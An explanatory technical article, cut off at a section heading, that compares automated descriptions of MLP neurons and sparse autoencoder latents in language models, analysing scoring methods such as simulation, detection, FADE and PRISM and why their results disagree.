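# Why descriptions of sparse autoencoder latents are harder to get right than descriptions of MLP neurons

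## Neurons, sparse autoencoder latents and how machines describe them

Automated interpretability uses one language model to write short descriptions of the parts of another. Each description names the kind of text that activates a part, such as "names of rivers" or "the start of a quotation". A large model has hundreds of thousands of these parts, too many to inspect by hand. Its outputs alone may not show whether it relies on a biased shortcut or misleads its users.

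Most of these descriptions are of either neurons or latents, and the word "unit" covers both. An MLP neuron is part of the model itself, while a latent is part of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate and much simpler network that researchers train on the model's internal activations. Researchers turned to latents because many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to describe briefly. Yet two studies from 2025 found that descriptions fit neurons better than latents on some measures, while other measurements favour latents. The results disagree partly because of how the units differ and partly because of what counts towards each score.

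### What a neuron is

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector of numbers for each token. This running vector, the residual stream, passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, a layer contains an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, also known as a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on one token at a time. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, write the feed-forward block as

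$$\mathbf{h} = \mathrm{act}(\tilde{\mathbf{h}}\,W_1)\,W_2$$

Here $\tilde{\mathbf{h}}$ is the vector of $d$ numbers that arrives from the attention block. The matrix $W_1$ expands it into a longer list, typically of $4d$ numbers, the function act transforms each number separately, and $W_2$ compresses the result back to $d$ numbers. An MLP neuron is one entry of the longer list. Its activation is $\mathrm{act}(\tilde{\mathbf{h}}\cdot\mathbf{w}_j)$, where $\mathbf{w}_j$ is the $j$-th column of $W_1$. This column acts as a fixed template, and the activation is high when the incoming vector matches it well. OpenAI's GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, has 48 layers with 6,400 neurons each, or 307,200 in all. Newer models such as Gemma and Llama also multiply each entry by another linear function of the same input, but a neuron is still one entry of the longer list.

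Neurons seem a natural place to look for meaning because the activation function acts on each one separately. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls such a set of coordinates a privileged basis, because the architecture somewhat encourages concepts to line up with single neurons. The residual stream has no such basis. If you scrambled its coordinates and undid the scrambling in the weights that read from it, the model would produce exactly the same outputs.

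Neurons often respond to more than one concept. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and a unit that responds to a single concept monosemantic.

The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons. A feature here is a property of the input that the network keeps track of, such as "this text is in Korean". As *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) points out, there are then too few neurons for each feature to have its own. The network can instead give every feature its own direction, a particular combination of neurons. A space of $n$ dimensions has only $n$ perpendicular directions, but the number of almost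 perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $n$. Because these directions overlap slightly, the presence of one feature looks like the faint presence of others, which is called interference. Rare features seldom occur together, so they interfere little. Elhage and colleagues showed the effect in a network that had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were often present, the network kept only the two most important, but when each was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, arranged as the points of a pentagon.

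Superposition may not be the only reason neurons are hard to interpret. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules superposition out, and the neurons were still not cleanly interpretable. They explain this with a toy example in which four equally common contexts, A to D, are each followed by a different token, and the model has a single on-off neuron. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts the token after A perfectly but gives three tokens equal probability in the other contexts, for an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3$, about 0.82. If it fires on A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is $\ln 2$, about 0.69, so the model predicts better with the less interpretable neuron.

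### What a latent is

If features are directions, one can try to recover the directions. An SAE attempts this by rebuilding the model's activations from a few active entries of a very long list. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from the AI company Anthropic. For an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$, the encoder computes the activation of latent $i$ as

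$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{W}^{\mathrm{enc}}_i\cdot\mathbf{x} + b^{\mathrm{enc}}_i\right)$$

ReLU replaces every negative number with zero, so a latent stays at zero unless $\mathbf{x}$ matches its encoder weights closely enough to clear a threshold that the bias $b^{\mathrm{enc}}_i$ sets. The decoder then rebuilds the vector:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = f_1(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_1 + f_2(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_2 + \dots + f_F(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_F + \mathbf{b}$$

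Each latent has its own learned direction $\mathbf{d}_i$, and the decoder adds up the directions of the active latents in proportion to their activations, plus a constant vector $\mathbf{b}$. $F$, the number of latents, is the SAE's width. Training minimises the average of

$$\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\|\mathbf{d}_i\|$$

The term on the left penalises reconstruction errors. The sum on the right, weighted by $\lambda$, penalises activity and so pushes the SAE to use few latents at once. It includes the length of each decoder direction because the SAE could otherwise avoid the penalty by shrinking every activation and lengthening every direction to compensate. Later designs change the ReLU or the penalty but keep the overall plan. The loss doesn't measure whether a latent responds to a single nameable concept, so researchers have to check that afterwards.

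Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. In each of them, fewer than 300 latents were active on the average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. Most papers use "features" for both latents and the properties that the model represents, which makes it easy to forget that the match between the two is a hypothesis.

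A neuron is part of the model, so deleting it changes what the model computes, whereas a latent is a learned approximation, and the model runs the same without the SAE. A description can therefore be right about a latent even when the latent poorly reflects what the model computes.

The other difference is how often the unit is active. A neuron usually has some non-zero value. GPT-2's activation function, for instance, turns negative inputs into small negative outputs and almost never returns exactly zero. A latent is zero on most text. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) puts activating texts at less than 0.01% of the relevant contexts for a latent. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025), a framework for scoring descriptions, tests what a neuron does by multiplying its current activation by various factors. For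 a latent, it multiplies the largest activation seen in a corpus instead, since a multiple of zero is still zero.

### From texts to a phrase

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method that later work adapts. GPT-4 wrote descriptions of every neuron in GPT-2 XL and then scored them. In its announcement, OpenAI reported over 1,000 neurons whose descriptions scored at least 0.8, where 1 would be perfect. That is roughly one in 300 of the model's 307,200 neurons, and OpenAI acknowledged that the vast majority of the descriptions scored poorly. It listed several likely reasons, including polysemantic neurons and neurons that represent a single concept people have no word for.

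To illustrate the procedure, suppose a latent activates only on the word "round" in the sense of drinks that one person buys for a group, as in "the next round is mine".

The researcher first runs a large body of text through the model and records the unit's activation at every token. Paulo and colleagues used 10 million tokens of web text. Even that much text provides little evidence about many latents. In an SAE with 131,000 latents, trained on Google's Gemma 2 9B, about 30% of the latents activated no more than 200 times and 15% never activated. Suppose the "round" latent activates at 300 of the 10 million tokens.

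The researcher picks a sample from the texts around those tokens. Paulo and colleagues took 40 examples of 32 tokens each. For the invented latent, the sample would include lines such as "she bought a round for the whole table" and "he slipped out before it was his round". Sampling only the strongest examples tends to produce a concise description that misses the unit's weaker activations, while sampling evenly across all activation strengths can produce one so broad that it hardly means anything.

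Then the researcher marks the tokens where the unit was active, so the example reads "she bought a <<round>> for the whole table". Many pipelines add each marked token's activation strength, often on a scale from 0 to 10.

The explainer, a capable language model, receives the marked examples and an instruction to state what the marked tokens have in common. A good answer for the invented latent would be "'round' in the sense of drinks bought for a group". A looser but very natural answer would be "the word 'round'". The instruction's wording can encourage the looser answer. In their main prompt, Puri and colleagues direct the explainer to the marked tokens, tell it to ignore the wider sentence "unless absolutely necessary", and ask for very few words.

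Finally, the researcher scores the phrase. The standard pipeline ends there, after one attempt at a description. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) instead uses an AI agent to propose competing descriptions and test them against new prompts in a loop, with better results than a single attempt.

### Four families of score

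Bills and colleagues scored descriptions by **simulation**. A language model, the simulator, reads the description and a text and predicts the unit's activation at every token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations. For example, in "Her round of golf ended before he bought the next round", the invented latent is active only on the last word. A simulator given the description "the word 'round'" predicts activity on both occurrences, so the correlation is 0.67 if each of the eleven words counts as one token. In a sentence where "round" refers only to drinks, the correlation would be 1.

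Real scores are mostly lower. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) applies the method to latents and lists the first five results from one layer. A description about the letter W and words that begin with it scored 0.55, and "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, worse than no description.

In **detection and fuzzing**, a scorer model gives a yes-or-no answer instead of predicting a number. In detection, the scorer reads the description and a whole text and judges whether the text activates the unit. In fuzzing, some tokens in the text are marked, and the scorer judges whether the right ones are marked. It should accept "she bought a <<round>> for the whole table" and reject "she bought a round for the <<whole>> table". Paulo and colleagues, who introduced both scores, argue that a description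 of a latent should above all distinguish the texts that activate it from those that do not. Both scores cost at most a fifth as much as simulation. The rank correlation with human ratings of 81 descriptions was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. Responsiveness and purity, two of the scores in FADE, are similar to detection in that a model rates how clearly existing texts express the described concept, and the researchers compare the ratings with the unit's activations.

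In a **generation** test, a model receives only the description and writes new texts that should activate the unit. The researcher then runs those texts through the model under study and checks whether the unit activates. Given only "the word 'round'", the writing model might produce "the table was perfectly round" or "the boxer fell in the third round", and the invented latent would stay at zero on both. FADE's clarity score is a generation test. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) uses all four FADE scores and separates clarity from the other three for this reason.

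**Intervention** tests the unit's effect on what the model writes. The researcher raises or lowers the unit's activation while the model produces text and checks whether the output moves towards the described concept. When Templeton and colleagues set a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge to ten times its maximum value, Claude began to identify itself as the bridge. FADE's faithfulness score works on the same principle. Intervention results can differ from those of all the other tests. Paulo and colleagues found a latent that makes the model produce words about reputation, although no simple phrase fits the texts on which it activates. The opposite also occurs. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons against both the neurons' activations and their causal effects. Even the most confident descriptions had high error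 rates in predicting when the neurons activate, and the neurons had little or no causal effect of the kind described.

### Recognising texts and writing them

Detection and generation both test whether a description matches the texts that activate a unit, but the same description can do well on one test and badly on the other. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, gives the example of a latent that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "'stop' after 'don't'", which is too narrow, loses points in a detection test because the scorer rejects every text in which "stop" follows "won't". It passes a generation test because the writer produces only sentences with "don't", and all of them activate the latent. The description "the word 'stop'" is too broad, so it does badly at generation, where most sentences containing "stop" don't activate the latent. It still does well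 at detection, provided the comparison texts are a random sample.

The invented latent shows how large the gap can get. The 10 million tokens make 312,500 texts of 32 tokens. Suppose that "round" occurs in 3,000 of them, and that 300 of those concern drinks and so activate the latent. A scorer with the description "the word 'round'" accepts all 300, but it also accepts 2,700 of the other 312,200 texts, or 0.9%. On a test with 100 activating texts and 100 random ones, it makes about one mistake and scores over 99%. If a writer uses the same description, and uses the senses of "round" in the same proportions as the corpus, only one in ten of its sentences activates the latent.

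Bayes' rule states the general point:

$$P(\text{activates}\mid\text{fits}) = \frac{P(\text{fits}\mid\text{activates})\,P(\text{activates})}{P(\text{fits})}$$

A description scores well on detection if $P(\text{fits}\mid\text{activates})$ is high and it fits few random texts. Generation depends on $P(\text{activates}\mid\text{fits})$, which is high only if the described concept is also hardly more common than the unit's activations. A description can therefore be less precise for detection than for generation, and the difference is greatest for a unit that responds to a small part of a familiar concept.

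Much of the leniency comes from choosing the comparison texts at random. If all 100 used "round" in some other sense, the scorer would accept every one and its accuracy would drop to 50%, the same as guessing. EleutherAI experimented with harder comparisons of this sort, drawn from latents with similar directions.

Puri and colleagues examined a real latent with this problem. It responds to the expression "under someone's belt", but its description was simply "belt". A model that rates existing texts can easily link that word to the texts that activate the latent, so the description scores high on responsiveness and purity. It scores low on clarity because sentences written about belts don't activate the latent. When EleutherAI had a model write ten texts from each of 300 descriptions of GPT-2 latents, a significant fraction of the descriptions yielded no text that activated the latent. EleutherAI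 suspected that either the model was a weak writer or the descriptions left out some necessary context.

A low generation score can thus result from a poor writer as well as a poor description. Templeton and colleagues measured how well the activating texts fitted their descriptions, but they had more trouble measuring how reliably texts that fitted a description activated the latent. This was harder because nobody has an unbiased way to produce texts about a concept, and because many latents may represent something more specific than a person can tell from the example texts.

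## The two studies in which neuron descriptions fit better

The two studies in which neuron descriptions fit better used different methods. Puri and colleagues scored descriptions with FADE, their own framework. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method that writes five descriptions for each unit. In both papers, neurons scored higher than latents on a generation test but lower on other measures.

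### FADE's four scores

FADE uses an evaluator, a language model that writes texts and rates them. Puri and colleagues used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. For ordinary text, they split part of the Pile, a public collection of web pages, research papers, code and books, into sentences and kept 5.4 million of them for testing.

For clarity, the generation test, the evaluator gets 15 requests per unit, each for a list of texts that express the described concept in varied styles and lengths. Let $C$ be the unit's activations on these texts and $N$ its activations on the ordinary sentences. Then

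$$\text{clarity}=\left|\,2\cdot\frac{\sum_{c\in C}\sum_{n\in N}\mathbf{1}[c>n]}{|C|\,|N|}-1\,\right|$$

Here $|C|$ and $|N|$ are the numbers of written texts and ordinary sentences, and $\mathbf{1}[c>n]$ is 1 if the written text activates the unit more than the ordinary sentence does, and 0 if not. The fraction, called the AUC, is the share of pairs in which the written text activates the unit more. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and clarity rescales it so that guessing scores 0 and perfect separation scores 1. Because of the absolute value, a unit also scores 1 if the written texts always activate it less than ordinary ones, which allows for neurons that mark a concept with an unusually low value.

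Responsiveness applies the same formula to existing texts. The evaluator rates 500 test sentences, 50 from those that activate the unit most and 450 from several bands of weaker activation. It gives a 0 if the described concept is absent, 1 if it is partly present and 2 if it is clearly present. The researchers discard the 1s, put the 2s in $C$ and the 0s in $N$, and compute the score as before. If fewer than 15 of the first 500 sentences are rated 2, they draw another 500.

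Purity uses the same ratings but penalises strong activations on unrelated text more heavily. It is the average precision,

$$\text{purity}=\sum_j (r_j-r_{j-1})\,p_j$$

To compute purity, one ranks the sentences from strongest to weakest activation and works down the list. At each position $j$, $r_j$ is the share of all concept sentences found so far, and the precision $p_j$ is the share of sentences so far that express the concept. If five sentences rank in the order concept, other, concept, other, other, the precision is 1 at the first concept sentence and 2/3 at the second, so purity is $\tfrac12\cdot 1+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac23$, or 0.83. Responsiveness is 0.67, because the concept sentence has the stronger activation in five of the six pairs and the weaker activation in one.

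Faithfulness is the intervention test. The model under study continues 50 random texts for 30 tokens each, and the researchers repeat this with the unit set to seven different multiples of a reference activation, from −50 to 50. The evaluator then judges how many continuations express the concept. If $R_0$ is the share when the unit is at zero and $R_{\max}$ the largest share at any setting,

$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{\max(R_{\max}-R_0,\,0)}{1-R_0}$$

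A unit that raises the share from 1 in 50 to 10 in 50 scores 0.18.

A neuron that responds to two unrelated things can do well on any of the four scores if its description names both, because the scores measure how well the description fits. For the same reason, a poor description can lower the purity score of a unit with only one meaning.

### Neurons lead on clarity alone

The main comparison uses Gemma-2-2b, a small Google model with 26 layers of 9,216 neurons each. Puri and colleagues drew 1,000 random neurons from layer 20 and 1,000 random latents from an SAE trained on the residual stream at the same layer. The SAE has about 16,000 latents and comes from Gemma Scope, Google's public set of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. For each neuron or latent, they found the 1,000 sentences that activated it most strongly in a separate set of 89 million, and gave the explainer a random 15 of them.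 They also scored neurons from three other layers.

| Units | Layer | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 3 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.009 |
| Neurons | 12 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.016 |
| Neurons | 20 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.011 |
| Neurons | 25 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.025 |
| 16K latents | 20 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | about 0.17 |

At layer 20, neurons score 0.10 higher than latents on clarity. Latents score 0.04 higher on responsiveness, 0.08 higher on purity and much higher on faithfulness. Converted back to AUC, the clarity scores mean that a text written from the description activates the unit more than an ordinary sentence does in roughly 84% of pairs for neurons and 79% for latents, provided the units respond by increasing their activation. Sampling error cannot explain the clarity gap, because with scores between 0 and 1 and 1,000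 units in each group, the standard error of the difference is at most 0.022. Showing the activations to the explainer in a different way did not change whether neurons or latents scored higher on any of the four measures.

The paper's abstract refers to "fundamental challenges in generating feature descriptions", particularly for SAEs. This claim is limited to the descriptions. Puri and colleagues read the latents' higher purity as a sign that latents are indeed more monosemantic than neurons, and they attribute the low clarity to descriptions that aren't precise enough.

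The evidence is the distribution of clarity scores, which for latents has an extra peak at the low end rather than being slightly lower than the neurons' throughout. Many of the latents in that peak have moderate or high responsiveness and purity, so their descriptions are close to the right concept but imprecise. Even if the other latents averaged 0.67 like the neurons, a group of 15% scoring zero would lower the overall average to 0.57. The low peak was more pronounced in a wider SAE with 65K latents.

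The latent for "under someone's belt", described as "belt", belongs to this group. So does a latent described as responding to frequent use of the token "self" in object-oriented programming, where "self" is the usual Python name for the object that a piece of code acts on. Its responsiveness is 0.93 and its purity 0.81, but its clarity is low. The latent doesn't activate on many occurrences of "self" and does activate on some other tokens, so the description leaves out what distinguishes the occurrences that activate it. The same happened with two other latents, one described as responding to forms of the word "make" and the other to expressions that introduce lists or explanations. Both seem to activate on a particular token in a particular context.

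The "self" description can score 0.93 for responsiveness because the comparison texts again make the test easy. Few of the 450 sentences from the weaker bands are likely to contain "self" in code, so most of the sentences that clearly fit the description will come from the 50 strongest, which were chosen because they activate the latent.

### What else differs between FADE's neurons and latents

Both sets of units come from layer 20, but the neurons reflect only the MLP step of the computation, while the latents come from the residual stream, which accumulates the output of every step so far. Some concepts may be easier to describe at one site than at the other, whatever the type of unit. Gemma Scope also includes SAEs for the MLP's output, which would have been a closer match to the neurons.

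The choice of layer matters at least as much. Of the four layers, layer 20 was the neurons' best on clarity, responsiveness and purity. At layer 12 their clarity was only 0.44, well below the latents' 0.57 at layer 20. Puri and colleagues also inspected 50 random units from layer 12 by hand and found them highly polysemantic. Averaged over the four layers, the neurons' clarity is 0.575, practically the same as the latents' score. A lead of 0.10 at one layer is therefore weak evidence about the model as a whole. The average doesn't show that the two types are equal, though, because the latents might also do worse at other layers.

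Puri and colleagues suspect that layer 20 came out best partly because they had tuned their description method there. It is less clear that the tuning favoured neurons over latents, since the latents also come from layer 20. The main prompt introduces the task as an investigation into "sparse autoencoders of a language model", so its wording should suit latents better, if it favours either type of unit.

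The clarity formula may raise neurons' scores. Texts written by GPT-4o mini differ from sentences in the Pile in more than their subject. They are tidier, for instance, and may differ in length. A neuron has some non-zero value on almost any text, so these differences could push its activations slightly up or down, and the formula's absolute value turns a shift in either direction into a positive score. A latent that is zero on most text is much less prone to such shifts. Scoring each unit with another unit's description would show how much of the neurons' 0.67 is due to this effect. Kopf and colleagues ran a similar check on their own scores.

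Purity may have the opposite bias. Puri and colleagues selected the 50 test sentences with the largest absolute activations, and a Gemma neuron's activation can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) found that large positive and large negative activations were about equally common in neurons of the newer Gemma 3 4B. The two signs respond to nearly perpendicular directions in the input, so the paper treats every neuron as two units, one for each sign. A short description will seldom cover both. If a FADE test mixes them, many strong activations would then occur on text unrelated to the description, and purity would fall. Latents don't have this problem because their activations never go below zero.

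The faithfulness gap is the largest and the hardest to interpret. To save computing time, Puri and colleagues ran the test only on units that had scored at least 0.5 on both clarity and responsiveness. The averages therefore either cover only the units that passed or count the rest as zero. The cutoff also excluded different shares of the neurons and the latents.

The size of the intervention also differs, because FADE multiplies a neuron's current activation but a latent's maximum. Suppose a neuron and a latent both peak at 5, and the neuron is currently at 0.02. The strongest setting raises the neuron to 1, a fifth of its peak, and the latent to 250, 50 times its peak. This may explain some of the difference between 0.01 and 0.17. The test also doesn't check whether the continuations remain grammatical or make sense.

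### PRISM's five descriptions per unit

The standard pipeline gives every unit one description, even when the unit responds to several things. Kopf and colleagues address this weakness with PRISM, which sorts the texts that activate a unit into groups and then describes each group separately.

PRISM uses 512-token excerpts from C4, a cleaned collection of web pages. It averages the unit's activation over each excerpt and samples 1,000 excerpts spread evenly across the top 1%. A separate model turns each excerpt into a vector that represents its meaning, and the k-means algorithm uses these vectors to group similar excerpts into five clusters. For each cluster, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro receives the 20 excerpts with the highest average activation, in which brackets mark the tokens that most activate the unit, and writes a short phrase describing what the excerpts have in common.

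One neuron in GPT-2 XL shows why this might help. OpenAI had listed it as possibly monosemantic, but PRISM's descriptions of it include quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles before certain nouns.

The number of clusters is always five, even for a unit with a single concept. Kopf and colleagues expect the five descriptions of such a unit to be similar, so they measure how monosemantic a unit is by the average similarity between its descriptions. By this measure, the Gemma Scope latents were the most monosemantic units in the study at every layer tested.

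The procedure suits rare latents less well. If a latent activates on one token in 100,000, scattered evenly through the corpus, only about 0.5% of 512-token excerpts contain an activation, so the latent does not activate on about half of the excerpts in the top 1%. PRISM still clusters these excerpts and may prompt Gemini to find a common theme in texts unrelated to the latent.

To score a description, Gemini writes 10 texts that include the described concept. The comparison set consists of 1,000 random texts from Cosmopedia, a public collection of text written by a language model. Kopf and colleagues average the unit's activation over each whole text and compute two scores. The AUC is the same share of winning pairs that appears inside FADE's clarity formula, without the absolute value. The mean activation difference, or MAD, also takes account of how large the differences are:

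$$\text{MAD}=\frac{\bar{c}-\bar{n}}{s_N}$$

The numerator is the unit's average activation on the written texts minus its average activation on the comparison texts, and $s_N$ is the standard deviation of its activations on the comparison texts. A MAD of 2 means that the unit's average activation is two standard deviations higher on the written texts than on the comparison texts.

### PRISM's results by model

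Kopf and colleagues tested neurons in GPT-2 XL and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Their latents came from residual-stream SAEs for GPT-2 Small and from Gemma Scope. The "best" columns show the highest score among each unit's five descriptions.

| Units | Best AUC (95% interval) | Average AUC of the five | Best MAD (± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.85 (0.78–0.91) | 0.65 | 2.98 ± 3.16 |
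| Llama 3.1 8B neurons | 0.71 (0.63–0.78) | 0.52 | 1.24 ± 2.51 |
| GPT-2 Small latents | 0.57 (0.53–0.61) | 0.51 | 6.01 ± 41.40 |
| Gemma Scope latents | 0.54 (0.45–0.62) | 0.43 | 5.26 ± 18.51 |

They conclude from the AUC figures that "neuron-based features yield more reliable interpretations than SAE-based features". Both groups of neurons score higher than both groups of latents, but much of that lead depends on taking the best of five descriptions. When averaged over all five, the Llama neurons score 0.52 and the GPT-2 Small latents 0.51, neither distinguishable from guessing. Only the GPT-2 XL neurons stay clearly ahead.

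Picking the best of five descriptions also raises the score by chance. With 10 written texts and 1,000 comparison texts, a worthless description gives a neuron an AUC that varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.09. The best of five such scores averages about 0.61. When Kopf and colleagues shuffled the descriptions of the GPT-2 XL neurons, the best of five scored 0.65. Compared with that baseline, 0.85 is a clear success and 0.71 a modest one. The latents score lower than a neuron would by chance, which suggests that the AUC works differently for a unit that is often silent. One difference is that the formula gives no credit for tied pairs, such as those in which the unit is silent on both texts.

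FADE's results for Gemma Scope strengthen this suspicion. PRISM's AUC of 0.54 is equivalent to a clarity of 0.08 on FADE's scale, whereas FADE measured 0.57 for latents from the same collection. The two studies used different layers, writers and descriptions. They also summarise a latent's activations differently. FADE takes the strongest activation in a sentence, while PRISM averages over up to 512 tokens, so a strong activation on one word adds very little to the average.

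The benchmark also includes descriptions made by other methods. One method, published by Gur-Arieh and colleagues in 2025, considers both the texts that activate a unit and the words the unit promotes in the model's output. Its descriptions, one per unit, scored 0.55 for the Llama neurons, 0.57 for the GPT-2 Small latents and 0.58 for the Gemma Scope latents. The intervals overlap widely, so the neurons no longer have an advantage, but the latents don't clearly have one either. The descriptions that GPT-4 wrote for GPT-2 XL neurons in 2023 scored 0.64. GPT-2 XL is therefore the only model whose neurons clearly lead under more than one method.

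The MAD reverses this ranking and puts both groups of latents ahead. Its averages are unstable, though, because the standard deviation for the GPT-2 Small latents is almost seven times the mean. Dividing by $s_N$ is a likely cause, since a latent that is almost always zero on the comparison texts has a tiny standard deviation and can get an enormous score if it reacts to the written texts. A few such latents can raise the average while most others stay near zero. With about 60 units per group, the difference between 5.26 for Gemma Scope and 2.98 for GPT-2 XL is smaller than its standard error, so the MAD provides no firm evidence for latents either.

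The sample is small in other ways. Kopf and colleagues chose 60 units per model, 20 from each of three layers, except for the GPT-2 Small latents, where they chose 59. They considered only units that already had published descriptions to compare with.

The biggest problem is that the neurons and latents come from different models: the neurons from GPT-2 XL and Llama, the latents from GPT-2 Small and Gemma. Even the two GPT-2 models aren't a close match, because GPT-2 Small has only a quarter as many layers as GPT-2 XL. The gap between the two groups of neurons is 0.14, the same as the gap between the Llama neurons and the GPT-2 Small latents. A difference between models could therefore produce a gap of that size without any difference between neurons and latents. The effect of layer is also inconsistent, since the AUC was highest in the middle layer in most of PRISM's models, while FADE's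 middle layer was the hardest to describe.

### Closer to a like-for-like test

A fair replication would apply FADE's or PRISM's scores to neurons and latents from the same site in the same model. A search found no such study from 2025 or 2026. *SharedSAE* (2026) does use FADE, but to score the latents of a single dictionary shared by several models.

The comparison that comes closest to like-for-like uses a detection test instead. In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) compared neurons with latents from SAEs that read the output of the same MLP, one matrix multiplication away. GPT-4o wrote a description of each unit and then judged which of 14 texts activated it. The neurons' advantage didn't reappear in either model tested. GPT-4o's accuracy was 0.710 for neurons and 0.782 for latents in layer 13 of Gemma-2-2b,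 and 0.751 and 0.817 in layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B.

Ye and colleagues also kept only the ten most active neurons at each token and set the others to zero. Accuracy rose to 0.772 in Gemma and 0.807 in Llama, within 0.01 of the latents' accuracy in both models. This change left the neurons' weights the same, so most of the latents' lead on this test seems to come from how rarely they activate, and little of it from better directions.

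The order of these scores is more informative than their absolute level. According to the paper, exactly two of the 14 texts activate the unit, so a scorer that rejected every text would be right 86% of the time, more often than GPT-4o was for any type of unit. Neurons in an untrained, randomly initialised Gemma still scored 0.679. The error ranges are also much wider than the gaps between the scores of neurons and latents, which Ye and colleagues regard as broadly comparable.

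A small check by hand is consistent with them. One of the researchers looked at the ten texts that most strongly activated each of 50 neurons and 50 latents from the Gemma layer, without knowing which was which, and found no clear pattern for 36 of the neurons and 35 of the latents.

Shabalin and Piotrowski compared units at the same site, although their learned units come from transcoders. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it learns to predict an MLP's output from its input instead of rebuilding one set of activations. Their test needs no descriptions. A judge, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, sees ten excerpts that activate one unit and ten that activate another, then decides which of the two units a further excerpt activates. The task is easy if each unit responds to something coherent.

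With the ten strongest excerpts for each unit, neurons in layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B did about as well as transcoder latents, but with excerpts from the whole range of activations, the neurons did noticeably worse. This fits FADE's mixed result. FADE based its descriptions on the strongest 0.001% of sentences, where a neuron may look as coherent as a learned unit. Its purity test also covers weaker activations, and the neurons did worse on that test.

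## The studies in which latents are easier to describe than neurons

In most published comparisons, latents are easier to describe than neurons, often by a wide margin. The studies use different models and choose units differently, but nearly all of them score a description against existing text, by simulation, detection or fuzzing. None of them uses a model to write new texts for testing a description, which is the method used in FADE's clarity test and PRISM.

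### Predicting a unit's activations

The earliest comparisons, from 2023, used simulation. Cunningham and colleagues took 150 latents from the residual stream of Pythia-70M, a six-layer model, and compared them with equal numbers of directions found by other methods. GPT-4 described each one from five 64-token fragments that strongly activated it, and GPT-3.5 used the description to predict its activations on five more such fragments and five random ones. The latents scored far higher than the alternatives in the early layers, but by layer 4 independent component analysis, an older statistical method, did about as well, and in the last layer the latents had almost no advantage.

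The paper's introduction describes latents as more interpretable than neurons, but the main comparison contains no MLP neurons. The closest comparison is with single coordinates of the residual stream, which Cunningham and colleagues found no easier to describe than random directions. MLP neurons appear only in an appendix, which reports "mixed success". Many latents scored higher than the neurons, but many others never activated. In an SAE with twice as many latents as neurons, fewer than half the latents might be active enough to score. The procedure also skips any unit whose activation varies in fewer than 20 of 50,000 fragments, so the averages leave out the rarest latents, which may be the hardest to describe.

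Bricken and colleagues made a closer comparison in the same year. They trained their SAE on the activations of the 512 MLP neurons in a one-layer model, so both types of unit came from the same site. A human rater, who didn't know which units were which, used a 14-point scale to score how confident, consistent and specific an interpretation of each unit could be. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, meaning the rater had no hypothesis for a typical neuron. Latents also did better in an automated test in which the AI model Claude wrote descriptions and predicted activations.

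Templeton and colleagues repeated the automated test on Claude 3 Sonnet, a far larger model. Claude 3 Opus described 100 random latents and 100 random neurons and predicted their activations on held-out text. The latents scored significantly higher on average. In another test, Claude rated how well activating text matched the unit's description, from 0 for irrelevant to 3 for a clean match. The latents again scored significantly higher than neurons from the previous layer. For 82% of the latents sampled from the smallest SAE, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the latent, so these latents didn't simply duplicate individual neurons.

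Puri and colleagues, who developed FADE, say that this work relies heavily on qualitative analysis. That is fair for much of the paper, which examines a few hand-picked latents and shows what happens when the researchers amplify them, and for one part of the comparison with neurons, a manual inspection of 50 units of each type. The criticism does not apply to the two automated tests, which gave numerical scores for randomly chosen units. A stronger objection is that the paper presents those scores only as plots, without stating the averages. The 0-to-3 rating also covers only text on which the unit is active, so it does not penalize a description that fits a lot of other text as well.

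### The same test on factual knowledge

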